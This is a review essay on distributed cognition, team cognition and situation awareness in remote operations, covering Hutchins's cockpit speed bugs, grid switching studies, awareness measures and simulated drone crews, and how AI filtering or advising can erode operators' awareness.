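# Distributed and team cognition in remote operations: how awareness is lost when AI mediates decisions in air traffic control, industry and ports

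## What distributed cognition, team cognition and situation awareness mean

Remote operation means monitoring or controlling equipment from a distance through displays, sensors and communication links. Controllers direct aircraft at airports they cannot see from a window, engineers run unstaffed pumping stations, and crane drivers move containers from an office. Companies and public bodies use remote operation where working on site is impractical, costly or dangerous. Remote operators know only what they learn from instruments and colleagues, and AI increasingly helps relay that information.

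Researchers use three ideas to study how people in these jobs keep or lose track of events. Distributed cognition treats understanding of events as a property of people and equipment together, team cognition treats it as a property of the team, and situation awareness, in its best-known form, treats it as a property of one person. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) applied the first two ideas to AI and expected problems with overloaded operators, lost awareness and poor coordination. Their position paper uses imagined scenarios in ports and reports no data, so these expectations are still hypotheses.

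### Where AI enters the chain

At a pumping station on a pipeline, for example, a sensor measures the pressure, and software turns the readings into a trend line or an alarm, which appears on a display in a control room a hundred kilometres away. An operator reads the display and phones the colleague who runs the next stretch of pipe, and one of them closes a valve.

AI can enter this chain as a filter between sensor and display that selects which of several hundred readings the operator sees and in what order. It can also act as an adviser, recommending an action ("close valve 4") but leaving the operator to take it. Or it can make the decision itself, closing the valve and informing the operator afterwards if its designers provided for that. One product may do all three at different times.

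What the operator can still check depends heavily on which of these roles the AI has. When it makes a recommendation, she usually has the readings as well and can compare the two. When it filters information, she may have nothing to compare, because a suppressed alarm does not appear on the screen. When it acts by itself, the plant changes and her understanding of it is out of date until she learns of the change, which the colleague down the line must learn of too. If the link to its supervisors breaks, the station is left with its fallback operation, meaning whatever it does by itself without them.

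### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The standard demonstration of distributed cognition comes from an airliner flown by two pilots sitting side by side, without remote control or AI. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins asked how a crew remembers the speeds it needs for landing. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, had watched more than 100 flights from the cockpit.

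A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an aircraft up at landing speed, so the crew extends slats and flaps (movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing) in stages as the aircraft slows. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Flying slower brings the aircraft close to a stall, and extending the surfaces much too early puts heavy air loads on them. The crew therefore needs half a dozen speeds, correct for that day's weight, at the busiest time of the flight.

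Hutchins gives the example of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 preparing to land. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still little to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight, 121,600 pounds, off the fuel panel. That pilot then opens a booklet of printed cards to the one for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both pilots can see it. The card lists speeds from 227 knots for a wing with nothing extended down to 128 knots for landing with full flaps. Because each card shows the speeds for a given weight, the pilots don't have to calculate or remember them.

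The same pilot then reads the speeds aloud. The flying pilot reads them back, and each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. A fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", sits inside the instrument and shows the target speed on the final approach.

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow and the needle sinks towards the first bug. The flying pilot calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks that the speed suits the call, then moves the handle. Before landing, a checklist makes both pilots compare the bugs on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card. At 500 feet the pilot who is not flying makes a callout such as "plus four, seven down": four knots above the target speed, descending at 700 feet per minute. From then on that pilot speaks up whenever the speed strays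 more than five knots from the target. This takes no arithmetic, since the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide and a glance tells whether the needle still points at it. (The engineer who wrote the specifications for the corresponding Boeing 757/767 instrument told Hutchins that they did not even fix that width. Pilots had found a use for it that no designer planned.)

Hutchins concluded that "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory". The card holds the relation between weight and speed for the working life of the aircraft, and the speed bugs hold the speeds for one approach. The spoken numbers last a second or two, and nobody knows how long the pilots themselves remember them. Speed bugs make the pilot's job easier, because the pilot only has to judge whether a needle is near a mark, but they leave the pilot's memory unchanged. Hutchins therefore rejected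 the usual description of them as memory aids.

Jacobsen and colleagues list three things that the theory is used to track, all of which are present in the cockpit. *Representation* is the form a speed takes at a given moment (print, a mark on a dial, a spoken phrase), which determines how long the information lasts and who can access it. *Communication* is the movement of that information from one form or person to another. A callout, for example, turns a position on a dial into sound, so the flying pilot can keep looking at other things. *Coordination* is how the separate contributions fit together, as when one pilot calls the setting and the other checks it and moves the handle. Jacobsen and colleagues' summary of Hutchins's earlier study of ship navigation shows the same pattern, with one crew member writing positions in a logbook and another reading them and adjusting the navigational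 tools to match.

The parts of a cognitive system don't have to be close together. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) draws the boundary of a cognitive process around the elements that work together in it, wherever they are. A pressure sensor and an operator a hundred kilometres away therefore belong to one system, just as two pilots do. Distance does remove some easy checks, however. In the cockpit, the speed card normally sits a few inches below the weight display, so a wrong card is easy to spot. This matters because comparing the two pilots' dials catches a slip in setting one speed bug, but not an error that both pilots copied from the wrong card. Similarly, two remote operators whose screens draw on the same AI filter can agree with each other and both be wrong.

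Hutchins called his account somewhat stylised. It describes the procedure as airlines prescribe it and does not count how often the cross-checks catch or miss an error. A later article, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, granted that he had improved on studies of single pilots but argued that he still did not fully describe the cockpit as a joint system of people and machines. His study is best read as a method for tracing where information sits and how it moves, rather than as an estimate of how reliable such systems are.

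### What it takes to be aware of a situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. Two pilots can lack it even when the speed is on the card, on both dials and spoken aloud, if neither realizes that the aircraft is about to stall. The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 at three levels, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, still builds on her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state in the near future. At the pumping station, level 1 is noticing that the pressure is falling, level 2 is understanding that the cause is a leak and not a faulty sensor, and level 3 is expecting the next station to run dry in twenty minutes. An operator with excellent displays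 can perceive everything relevant and still not understand what it means.

The committee used two more of Endsley's definitions for groups. *Team* situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their own job requires. If the person at the valve doesn't know about the leak, it doesn't help that someone else in the room does. *Shared* situation awareness is narrower. It is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the matters their jobs have in common. Nobody needs to know everything, and the committee recommended tailoring displays to each role to limit overload, while letting people switch a colleague's information on and off.

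AI makes shared situation awareness harder to maintain. People and AI systems take in information through different channels and interpret it with different models, so the National Academies committee saw many ways their understanding of a situation could diverge. It wanted research on how to keep people informed about an AI system's status, its current goals and tasks, the validity of its data, its confidence and its next actions. In the pipeline example, the operator would have to keep track of both the pipeline and the software that monitors it.

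Endsley's three-level model of situation awareness is by far the most popular, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. *State-of-Science*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, reviews the dispute. One objection is that the model encourages people to score awareness against a fixed "ground truth", even though experts often work well from a sparse picture that matches the scene only loosely, and their own actions keep changing the scene. Researchers are more divided over whether devices can hold awareness too, a claim made in the theory of distributed situation awareness. Stanton and colleagues used the loss of Air France flight 447 to illustrate the case for this view. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the automation no longer had a valid speed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then did not understand why it had disconnected, what inputs would stabilise the aircraft,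 or that it had stalled and was falling fast. An analysis that began with the pilots' minds would miss the first half of that sequence. The aircraft's automation did not use machine learning, but an AI adviser can run short of valid data in much the same way.

### Team cognition: shared knowledge or interaction

Whether the pipeline operator has to phone her neighbour depends on what the neighbour already expects of her. Team cognition covers both this kind of knowledge and the exchanges team members use to coordinate. The older account focuses on *shared mental models*, which are matching ideas that team members hold about the task and the team. *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure*, a paper on military command and control, summarises their main benefit as a common understanding of who is responsible for which task.

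Such knowledge makes *implicit coordination* possible. Some researchers use the phrase to mean acting together without overt communication. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues, 2016) instead follows Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who in 1999 defined it as relying on anticipation of teammates' needs. In that sense, a message sent before anyone asks for it is implicit coordination, while a reply to a request is explicit coordination.

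Anticipating is meant to reduce *communication overhead*, the time and attention spent exchanging information. Researchers measure anticipation with the anticipation ratio, the number of communications divided by the number of requests. A team that exchanges 60 messages has a ratio of 6 if 10 of them are requests, and 2 if 30 are. Earlier studies that Butchibabu and colleagues reviewed linked implicit coordination to faster work under time pressure and fewer errors under heavy workload.

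Butchibabu and colleagues' own experiment tested which unprompted messages help. Thirteen teams of four people searched simulated rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. The conditions were close to those of remote work, since boards separated the participants, each person saw only the blocks in the room they were in, and all communication went through preset chat messages. On the most complex task, the five fastest teams sent more messages about what they would do next, relative to messages about what had just changed, than the five slowest teams did (p = .039). The sample is small, and the comparison leaves out the teams in the middle and cannot show whether the messages made the teams faster. But the paper cites a similar result from 2012, in which simulated software agents that shared their intentions did better than agents that shared facts about the world. If this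 holds for AI in a control room, telling operators what the system is about to do helps them more than giving them another status update.

The psychologist Nancy Cooke told the podcast MINDWORKS that members of good teams knew one another's roles, spoke only about the important parts of a situation and talked less than members of poor teams. But Marlow and colleagues (2018) point to earlier findings that teams perform better when they share more information, including information only some members hold. These findings are compatible because a team can send few messages and still pass on everything that matters. Research on wordless coordination remains thinner than research on talk, as *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) noted.

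Cooke and others hold a rival view, that team cognition is the interaction between team members rather than the knowledge they share. *Team coordination dynamics* reports an experiment that gives this view some support. Teams returned for a second session with either the same members or new ones, and faced "roadblocks", which were unfamiliar changes in the task. The mixed teams adapted better than the intact ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a long shared history mattered most. Teams with more stable coordination also overcame more roadblocks. This does not refute the older account, because an intact team may share plenty of knowledge that fits only the old routine. But it is evidence against treating familiarity as a reliable sign of good coordination. David and colleagues (2026) have since argued that the ability to rearrange who coordinates with whom is an important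 part of a team's resilience.

The two views give designers of AI different goals. On the first, the system and the people working with it need accurate models of each other. On the second, success depends on the right message passing at the right moment, which an observer can check in a log without testing what anyone knows.

### Too much to do, and too little

Cognitive overload occurs when a task demands more attention and memory than a person can give it. In remote operation, it typically comes from alarms, messages and screens that compete for one operator's attention. AI can reduce overload by filtering this information, but it can also add to it. Jacobsen and colleagues worry about systems that never discard old information and keep raising alerts that no longer match conditions.

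A person who only supervises automation becomes slower to notice that it has failed and less able to take over, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task that they gave to an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Lapses of vigilance, complacency, lost skill and poorer feedback could all have contributed, but Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively watching the program solve it.

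The experiment used an expert system from 1995, which is very different from current AI, but the proposed mechanism should still apply because it lies in the person using the system. Current systems may make the problem worse in one respect. In the experiment, the program failed and people had to take over, whereas an AI adviser can keep producing fluent, plausible but wrong recommendations, so that nothing prompts the operator to step in.

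The effect of partial automation depends on which part of the job the computer takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. Letting the computer carry out the chosen actions improved performance while the automation worked, but hurt recovery when it failed. Letting it choose between options lowered workload and raised awareness, though performance barely improved. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to be able to take over when they must.

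All this explains why low workload does not guarantee good awareness. Adams and Pew argued in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that people have to construct their awareness continuously, using the same mental resources as the task. An overloaded operator has no resources left for this. But an operator with spare capacity does not automatically use it to keep the picture up to date, and one who does may report a fairly high workload for that reason. A calm control room can therefore mean either that the staff have the situation under control or that they have stopped following it. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink accordingly listed lost awareness and unbalanced workload separately among their six pitfalls of automation.

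### Measuring awareness and workload

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know. The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays, asks questions such as "which aircraft will need a new altitude next?" and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The method is objective, but it needs a simulator that can stop, and it covers only what the experimenter thought to ask. It also rewards what a person remembers. A pilot who relied on the speed bugs and could not recite the speeds would score lower, although in Hutchins's account the speeds were safely stored in the cockpit.

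The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while the work continues and the displays stay visible. The operator accepts each question before answering it. The time to accept indicates workload and the time to answer indicates awareness, so operators benefit from knowing where to look. Its weakness is that people put off or ignore questions when they are busiest, which is when awareness is most at risk. A question can also draw attention to something the operator had overlooked.

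With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves after the task. The usual score is understanding (U) minus the difference between the demand for attention (D) and its supply (S), or U − (D − S). SART needs few resources and works in live operations. However, someone who missed an event does not know they missed it and may still give a high rating. The formula also mixes workload into awareness, since the score drops when demand rises even if understanding stays the same.

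The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures only workload. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose the more important factor in each of 15 pairs, which determines how the ratings are weighted in the average. Many researchers skip this step and use the plain mean. A single score for a whole session can hide two very busy minutes in an otherwise boring hour, a common pattern in supervisory work. A low score can also mean either that the automation has helped the operator or that the operator has dropped out of the loop.

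## Electricity grid switching: awareness spread over people and devices

SAGAT, SPAM, SART and the NASA-TLX all measure one person at a time. This makes them awkward for studying a job such as taking a high-voltage circuit out of service, where one person gives instructions from a control room, others operate switches at distant substations, and nobody could describe the whole job in detail. *Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008) covers two such jobs on the electricity grid of England and Wales. Paul Salmon, a human factors researcher, followed them to test a theory that treats awareness as something a whole system of people and devices can have or lack. The people he observed worked with telephones, diagrams, logs and databases, but no AI. Both jobs ended without incident, so the study describes normal work.

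### Who knew what on the grid

Staff could control the network's 341 substations remotely from one centre. A separate centre coordinated maintenance, so that supplying power and keeping people safe were separate jobs. Before anyone touches a transformer or a line, engineers have to disconnect it from every source of voltage, lock the switches open, put up caution signs and connect the equipment to earth. Planners also have to make sure the remaining circuits can carry the load.

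The first job involved four people and took three circuits out of service at a substation in East London, one of them to make way for a new transformer. The second job involved seven people. One party worked at a rural substation, another at the far end of the line and a third on the overhead line between them. Two observers sat with the control room operator while a third went to a substation. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the operator and the senior engineers about their decisions, and an expert from the company checked the results.

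Salmon counted the "information elements" that each person used, such as "isolation", "earthing" or "switching log". In East London the two engineers at the substation used 77 each, the control room operator 53 and an operator at the central command centre 44. On the rural job the two main engineers used 91 and 84, the control room operator 67, the command centre operator 57 and the contact for the line crew 43. The person directing the work therefore used less information than the people he directed. He knew what each party was doing, why, and what it would do next, while the engineers dealt with particular fuses, locks and cabinets. (The counts show how much information each role took. They don't show whether anyone had it right.)

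Most of this knowledge moved by telephone, in what the theory calls *transactions*, exchanges that pass on the awareness another person or device needs. The operator read out his instructions one by one, and the engineer wrote each down and read it back. Engineers also had to report their progress, which the operator recorded in the switching log. The engineer and the operator used the same words for different purposes. An open switch is a finished step for the engineer, but to the operator it may mean that a crew thirty miles away can start.

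The weak point was contact with engineers in the field, who often worked away from a landline or out of mobile range. Until they called, the operator knew only what they had last reported, and sometimes he did not know where they were. Neither job suffered, because another call could bring him up to date, but he was also handling work elsewhere on the grid. Better phone coverage would not fix another gap in the procedure, because a readback, like the pilots' comparison of their dials, cannot catch an error in the original message.

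Salmon credited the good result to reliable communication links, strict procedures, the structure of the network and clear roles. This is plausible, but he judged the quality of awareness largely by how well the work went, and he had no failed job for comparison. The study shows who held which information more convincingly than it shows what made the system safe.

### The gas analyser and the six tenets

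The study is based on the theory of distributed situation awareness. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues set out its foundations in 2006 in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, drawing on Hutchins's work on distributed cognition. They defined this awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", meaning the knowledge in use at a given moment, whether a person or a device holds it.

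In their example, a firefighter carries a handheld gas analyser into a burning building. The analyser measures a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and shows that it could be hazardous. The firefighter reads the display, recognises a personal risk and decides to leave. Nobody has spoken, and the incident commander outside has not seen the reading, but the commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and switches to a defensive response.

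Stanton and colleagues proposed six tenets, all of which the example illustrates:

1. People and devices both hold situation awareness. The analyser holds the fact that gas is present.
2. Different agents (people or devices) have different views of the same scene.
3. Whether two agents' awareness overlaps depends on their goals. The analyser is there to measure gas, the firefighter judges the risk and the commander chooses a response.
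4. Communication can be non-verbal and can rest on custom. The pause in the doorway works as a warning only for someone who knows how firefighters normally behave.
5. Awareness holds loosely coupled systems together. Only the passing on of awareness about the gas connects the analyser to the commander.
6. One agent can make up for another's loss of awareness. A firefighter who has not noticed the gas can learn of it from the analyser, a colleague or the commander.

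They added *meta-awareness*, which is knowing who knows what. An engineer does not have to remember a fact if she knows whom to ring for it. By the time of their *State-of-Science* review, Stanton and colleagues had expanded the list to eight tenets and given a larger role to schemas, the mental templates that people build from experience and use to interpret new events.

### Compatible or shared awareness

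Stanton and colleagues doubted that teams should always aim for shared awareness in Endsley's sense. They argued that people with different goals rarely have the same awareness, even when they look at the same information. Such people need compatible awareness, meaning views that differ but fit together well enough for the joint task. Salmon compared this to cogs in a machine, each of which only has to mesh with the cogs next to it. He concluded that designers should give people what their roles require rather than give everyone everything.

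He treated the advice to give everyone everything as a consequence of the shared view. This is a little unfair, because Endsley's definition covers only the common ground between jobs, and the National Academies committee also wanted tailored displays. The real disagreement is about that common ground. An operator and an engineer can have quite different ideas of why a circuit is off, but they need to agree on whether it is off. Compatibility therefore seems to require some sharing, and the theory offers no general test for how much.

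### Drawing a network and breaking a link

Researchers who use the theory draw *propositional networks*, which map the information in a system. They first interview people about decisions they made, asking, for example, what information mattered most and whether they doubted any of it. They then pick out the content words in the answers, which become the network's elements. One naval expert said that the plan depended on the nature of the threat, the intelligence available and climatic conditions, which gave the elements "threat", "intelligence" and "weather". Elements can also come from transcripts, task descriptions and manuals. Finally, the researchers join the elements with labelled links to form simple statements, such as "contact *has* heading", and mark who uses each element in each phase of the task.

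When Stanton and colleagues applied this method to a simulated frigate operations room, they found 64 elements, 12 of which had five or more links. The crew used ten of those 12 while engaging targets, but only five while identifying them. The method depends on what people remember and choose to mention. In *Distributed Situation Awareness*, a later thesis with the same main title as Salmon's, Sørensen (2012) found that logs of teams' written messages captured more of the expected concepts than interviews held afterwards.

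An invented case shows what such a network can reveal. At 9:00 a line is out for repair, and transformer 2 at a nearby substation has to carry the whole load until the line returns. The line was due back at noon, but the repair crew has just told the control room that it needs until 18:00.

| Information element | Who or what holds it | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer 2's oil is at 80 °C and rising by 3 °C an hour | Gauge, site engineer | Control room operator |
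| The transformer switches itself off at 95 °C | Site engineer, operator | Nobody |
| The transformer carries the whole load until the line returns | Site engineer, operator | Nobody |
| The line returns at 18:00 | Operator, repair crew | Site engineer |

The site engineer expects the oil to reach 89 °C by noon and then cool, so he has no reason to call. The operator sees a normal load and no alarm. She phones everyone whose switching steps have changed, as the procedure requires, but the site engineer has no switching to do. At 14:00 the oil reaches 95 °C and the transformer shuts down, four hours before the line is due back.

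Every reading was correct and everyone followed the procedure. A SAGAT test at 10:00 would probably have given both people good marks, since each knew what their own job required. The important fact was that the transformer would fail before the line returned. This follows from the table, but no person or device held both of the facts needed to work it out. A single link would have been enough, either a call to the engineer about the new finish time or a temperature reading in the control room. This is what Stanton and colleagues meant when they argued that the links in a network matter more than its nodes.

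### Do devices have awareness, and can the theory predict anything?

Many researchers object to the first tenet. In Endsley's view, the gauge only holds data, which someone may or may not become aware of. Stanton and colleagues had hedged the claim from the start, writing that devices have awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". The dispute is therefore partly about wording, since an analyst who writes "the gauge holds the temperature" will draw the same network as one who writes "the gauge is aware of the temperature".

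The word "awareness" still matters when someone uses it to judge a system. If a fact sits in a device that nobody reads, calling the system aware of it hides the problem that the network is supposed to expose. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) attributes awareness to AI agents that can make decisions independently but not to non-intelligent machines, so the gas analyser would not qualify.

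A more serious objection is that the theory may describe failures after the fact without predicting them. The transformer example was easy to construct because the outcome was already known. Someone drawing the network that morning would have had no special reason to connect the oil gauge with the repair crew. Even the frigate's 64 elements form 2,016 possible pairs, and the six tenets do not rank them by importance. Salmon suggested removing elements from a network to see whether the system could still do its task, which would at least test it before a failure. In 2006 Stanton and colleagues only hoped that simulations might one day predict failures, but they did offer some hypotheses. One was that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of active elements. Another was that requiring people to communicate more can harm awareness by slowing them down and drawing their attention to things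 they do not need.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker also criticised the concept of situation awareness, for treating people like broken components. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) replied that they would agree if the concept worked that way, but that in their theory systems lose awareness, not people. Salmon's thesis describes how the pilots of two US Air Force fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for hostile aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people. Earlier researchers had concluded that proper use of the available communication channels could have prevented the shootdown. Salmon argued that a person can understand everything they have been told and still act disastrously because they never received a necessary fact. This is a fairer account of many accidents than "the operator lost awareness", though people can also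 miss what is in front of them.

In the *State-of-Science* review, Stanton and colleagues proposed to settle the dispute by matching the model to the problem. Models of individual awareness suit stable tasks with a known correct procedure, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks. When the situation is changing and many people and devices depend on each other, models of distributed awareness fit better. On the grid, an investigator might use SAGAT to check whether the operator had noticed an alarm, and a network to trace where the new finish time went. The proposal is sensible in practice, but it makes the theories harder to test against each other, since a poor result can always be attributed to choosing the wrong model.

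### Sørensen's tests

Linda Sørensen provided some of the quantitative data that the theory lacked by having 60 teams of five students play a strategy game on a chessboard. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and controlled one piece. The teams had to take red pieces and spare the others, and in some games they could not tell the colours apart until a player revealed them. Students could communicate only by instant message, and only with the teammates their team's structure allowed them to contact.

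| Structure | Share of red pieces taken | Rate of wrong takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (messages pass along a line) | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Y (a line that forks at one end) | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Circle (each player has two neighbours) | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Wheel (all messages go through one player) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All-connected | 0.39 | 0.15 |

To measure distributed awareness, Sørensen ran the messages through a text-analysis program that extracted their main concepts, then calculated the share relevant to the game. A team with 30 relevant concepts and 20 irrelevant ones would score 0.6. The score had a very strong positive correlation with the share of red pieces taken (r = 0.923) and a moderate negative correlation with wrong takes (r = −0.520).

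The all-connected teams produced the most concepts, but the smallest share of those concepts was relevant, and these teams took many wrong pieces. This fits the 2006 hypothesis that extra communication can do harm, so "links matter more than nodes" cannot be read as advice to connect everyone. The wheel teams had the worst record for taking wrong pieces, yet the grid's control room, with one operator at the hub, closely resembles a wheel and worked well. This may be because the control room had trained staff, readbacks and fixed roles, while the wheel teams were students who had just met.

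A correlation of 0.923 is remarkably, perhaps suspiciously, high. The list of relevant concepts included "take", "red" and "reveal", which a team will naturally write about while taking red pieces. Success may therefore have led to the relevant talk as much as it resulted from it. The score also covers only what people wrote to each other, so it cannot support the claim that devices hold awareness. Cooke's view of team cognition as interaction would have led to much the same prediction.

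Sørensen then compared the messages of six of the more successful teams with those of six less successful ones. The better teams sent 2,444 situation reports against 1,140, while the number of requests was almost identical (952 and 958). Dividing all messages by requests, as in the anticipation ratio, gives about 4.5 for the better teams and 3.1 for the others. Members of the weaker teams volunteered less information, and more of their messages were unrelated to the task (14 per cent against 3 per cent). These teams also relied more heavily on a single player to keep the conversation going. Sørensen called this analysis exploratory and drew no conclusion about cause.

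### What changes when an AI joins the network

None of these studies included an AI, but the tenets have consequences for a control room that installs one, some of them encouraging. The sixth tenet implies that software could make up for gaps in the operator's awareness. The software could show the age of every report on her screen, or detect when an oil temperature and a finish time together mean trouble.

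The same software could also hold awareness that no person has. Suppose that at 9:30 it estimates a 40 per cent chance that transformer 2 will shut down at 14:00, but does not display this because the threshold for a warning is 50 per cent. Under the first tenet, the system is now aware of the danger, but this does not help the customers who lose power. If the theory is right, a more capable AI will not by itself make operations safer, because its conclusions help only when a transaction carries them to someone who can act. A company could test this by improving the software's forecasts and its messages separately.

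Automation can also remove transactions that nobody had listed. If an AI sends switching instructions to the engineers' tablets and collects their confirmations, all the required information still gets through, probably faster. But the operator no longer makes the calls from which she learned where people were and how the work was going. The firefighter's pause in the doorway was a message of this kind. Designers would not think to replace it, because none of them had put it there. Operators in such a control room would probably do well on routine work and badly when they suddenly have to find out what is happening in the field.

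Awareness can also be lost when agents interpret the same situation in incompatible ways. An engineer considers a circuit isolated when someone has checked the switch, opened it, locked it and hung a caution sign on it. A program that reads remote signals may classify the circuit as isolated as soon as the switch reports "open". The difference can go unnoticed for months, until the program counts an unlocked switch as safe. Stanton and colleagues interpret the loss of Air France flight 447 partly as a case of key agents combining the available information in different and incompatible ways. They consider it plausible that the flying pilot took the noise and buffeting for signs of flying too fast and pulled the nose up, when the aircraft was heading into a stall.

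Recent AI agents make compatibility harder to maintain because they can change. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update, a new tool or accumulated memory can alter how an agent behaves, sometimes without its users noticing. On the grid, people knew whom to ring because roles were fixed. An operator who learned in March what the AI monitors may be wrong by June. Lou and colleagues also argue that regular updates between a person and an AI can widen a misunderstanding instead of correcting it, and that the two can share awareness even though the person has lost real oversight. Their paper is a commentary without an experiment, and it extends Endsley's idea of team awareness, not the distributed theory. The concern still applies to both, because both assume that exchanging information tends to bring views into line.

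### Frameworks for teams of people and AI

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, tried to adapt the theory to AI teammates. Their framework starts from a loop that the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976, in which a mental model of the situation guides action, action explores or changes the world, and the result updates the model. The framework gives the person and the AI one loop each and adds a third for the team. The team loop consists of *teaming understanding* (what the members have established about the team, the task and how they communicate), *teaming control* (who does what, and who has authority over it) and the world they act on.

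The *transactive part*, the portion of each member's knowledge and action that passes into the joint work, connects the individual loops to the team's. In the transformer example, the new finish time stayed in the operator's own loop when it should have passed into the transactive part. Gao and colleagues consider this part more critical to how a team works than anything inside the individual members. They still distinguish people from AI. Engineers can modify an AI's model and abilities while it is in service, and an AI can give all information equal priority, whereas people can attend to only a little at a time. The person still makes the final decision.

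Gao and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiment. They claim that a team's performance will hold up, whatever happens to its processes, as long as teaming understanding and teaming control remain good. This claim is close to circular. To test it, researchers would need to measure understanding and control without looking at performance, which Salmon also found difficult on the grid.

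Gao and colleagues' diagram also starts from one person and one AI. Naikar, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, criticise current models of human–machine teaming for this. They note that in emergencies such as wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic, several distributed teams do the work using many connected technologies. The diagram can include any number of agents, as Gao and colleagues replied in anticipation of this criticism, but each one adds design work. The seven people on the rural switching job formed 21 possible pairs, and adding one AI makes 28. For each of the seven new pairs, someone has to decide what should pass between the software and that person, and what the others need to know about it. Sørensen's all-connected teams suggest that sharing everything with everyone would be a poor choice.

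## Drone crews in the laboratory: distance, workload and a software teammate

Nobody could follow every exchange among the seven people on the rural switching job. A simulated drone crew has only three members, so researchers can log every message, move one member to another room or replace one with software, and see what changes. Nancy Cooke, who regards team cognition as interaction, has studied such crews since the late 1990s, first in New Mexico and then in Arizona. Most participants were students or other volunteers with a few hours of training. The software pilot in some crews was a rule-based program from the 2010s, older than today's language models.

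### Three jobs and one photograph

The crew photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera and needs the aircraft at an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 9 to 12 targets.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best order of messages at each target. First, the navigator tells the pilot about the target (*information*). Then the pilot and photographer agree on altitude and airspeed (*negotiation*). Last, the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good (*feedback*), which is how they know whether the aircraft can move on.

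The coordination score is calculated from the times of these three messages:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Here I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If they come at minutes 2, 5 and 8, the score is 6 / 3 = 2. If the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute 2 and the navigator's information only arrives at minute 5, the score is 3 / 6 = 0.5. A score above 1 means that the information and negotiation came in the right order. The score also rises when the pilot and photographer leave the negotiation until just before the photograph, so a higher score is not always better.

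For a separate performance score, each crew starts a mission with 1,000 points and loses points for time spent in alarm or warning states, missed waypoints and photographing targets too slowly.

### Crews in one room and crews apart

*The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control* (Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments on distance, each with 20 crews. Half the crews sat together in one room. In the other half, one member worked in a separate location and the other two sat behind partitions. Everyone talked over headsets, as drone operators do even when they sit side by side. After four missions with nine targets, the workload rose to 20 targets and the route planning became harder. The researchers expected the separated crews to learn more slowly and to suffer more from the higher workload.

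Neither happened. In the first experiment, the crews in one room averaged 446 points on the fourth mission and the separated crews 420. On the fifth, which had 20 targets, the crews in one room averaged 338 and the separated crews 378, so the crews in one room lost more than twice as many points (p = .02 for the difference). Distance had no overall effect on performance across the seven missions, and there was none in the second experiment either. To avoid missing possible effects, the researchers counted any result with p below .10 as significant. This makes chance findings more likely, so the evidence that distance helped is weaker than the evidence that it did no harm.

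Distance did change how the crews communicated. Observers checked at set moments whether each crew showed certain good habits, and crews sharing a room showed them more often. Most of the difference was that they talked more about their performance before and after a mission, and some was that they more often pointed out newly assigned targets in advance. The two groups did equally well on the exchanges needed to take a photograph, and observers rated their teamwork about the same overall. Talking less about performance might matter more over months, when a crew has to learn from its mistakes, than it did in two five-hour sessions.

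The researchers also tested crew members' knowledge, for example by asking which messages a task required. They concluded that distance affected knowledge as well as communication, but that separated crews made up for this by coordinating differently. They measured situation awareness by asking questions during the flight, much as SPAM does, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

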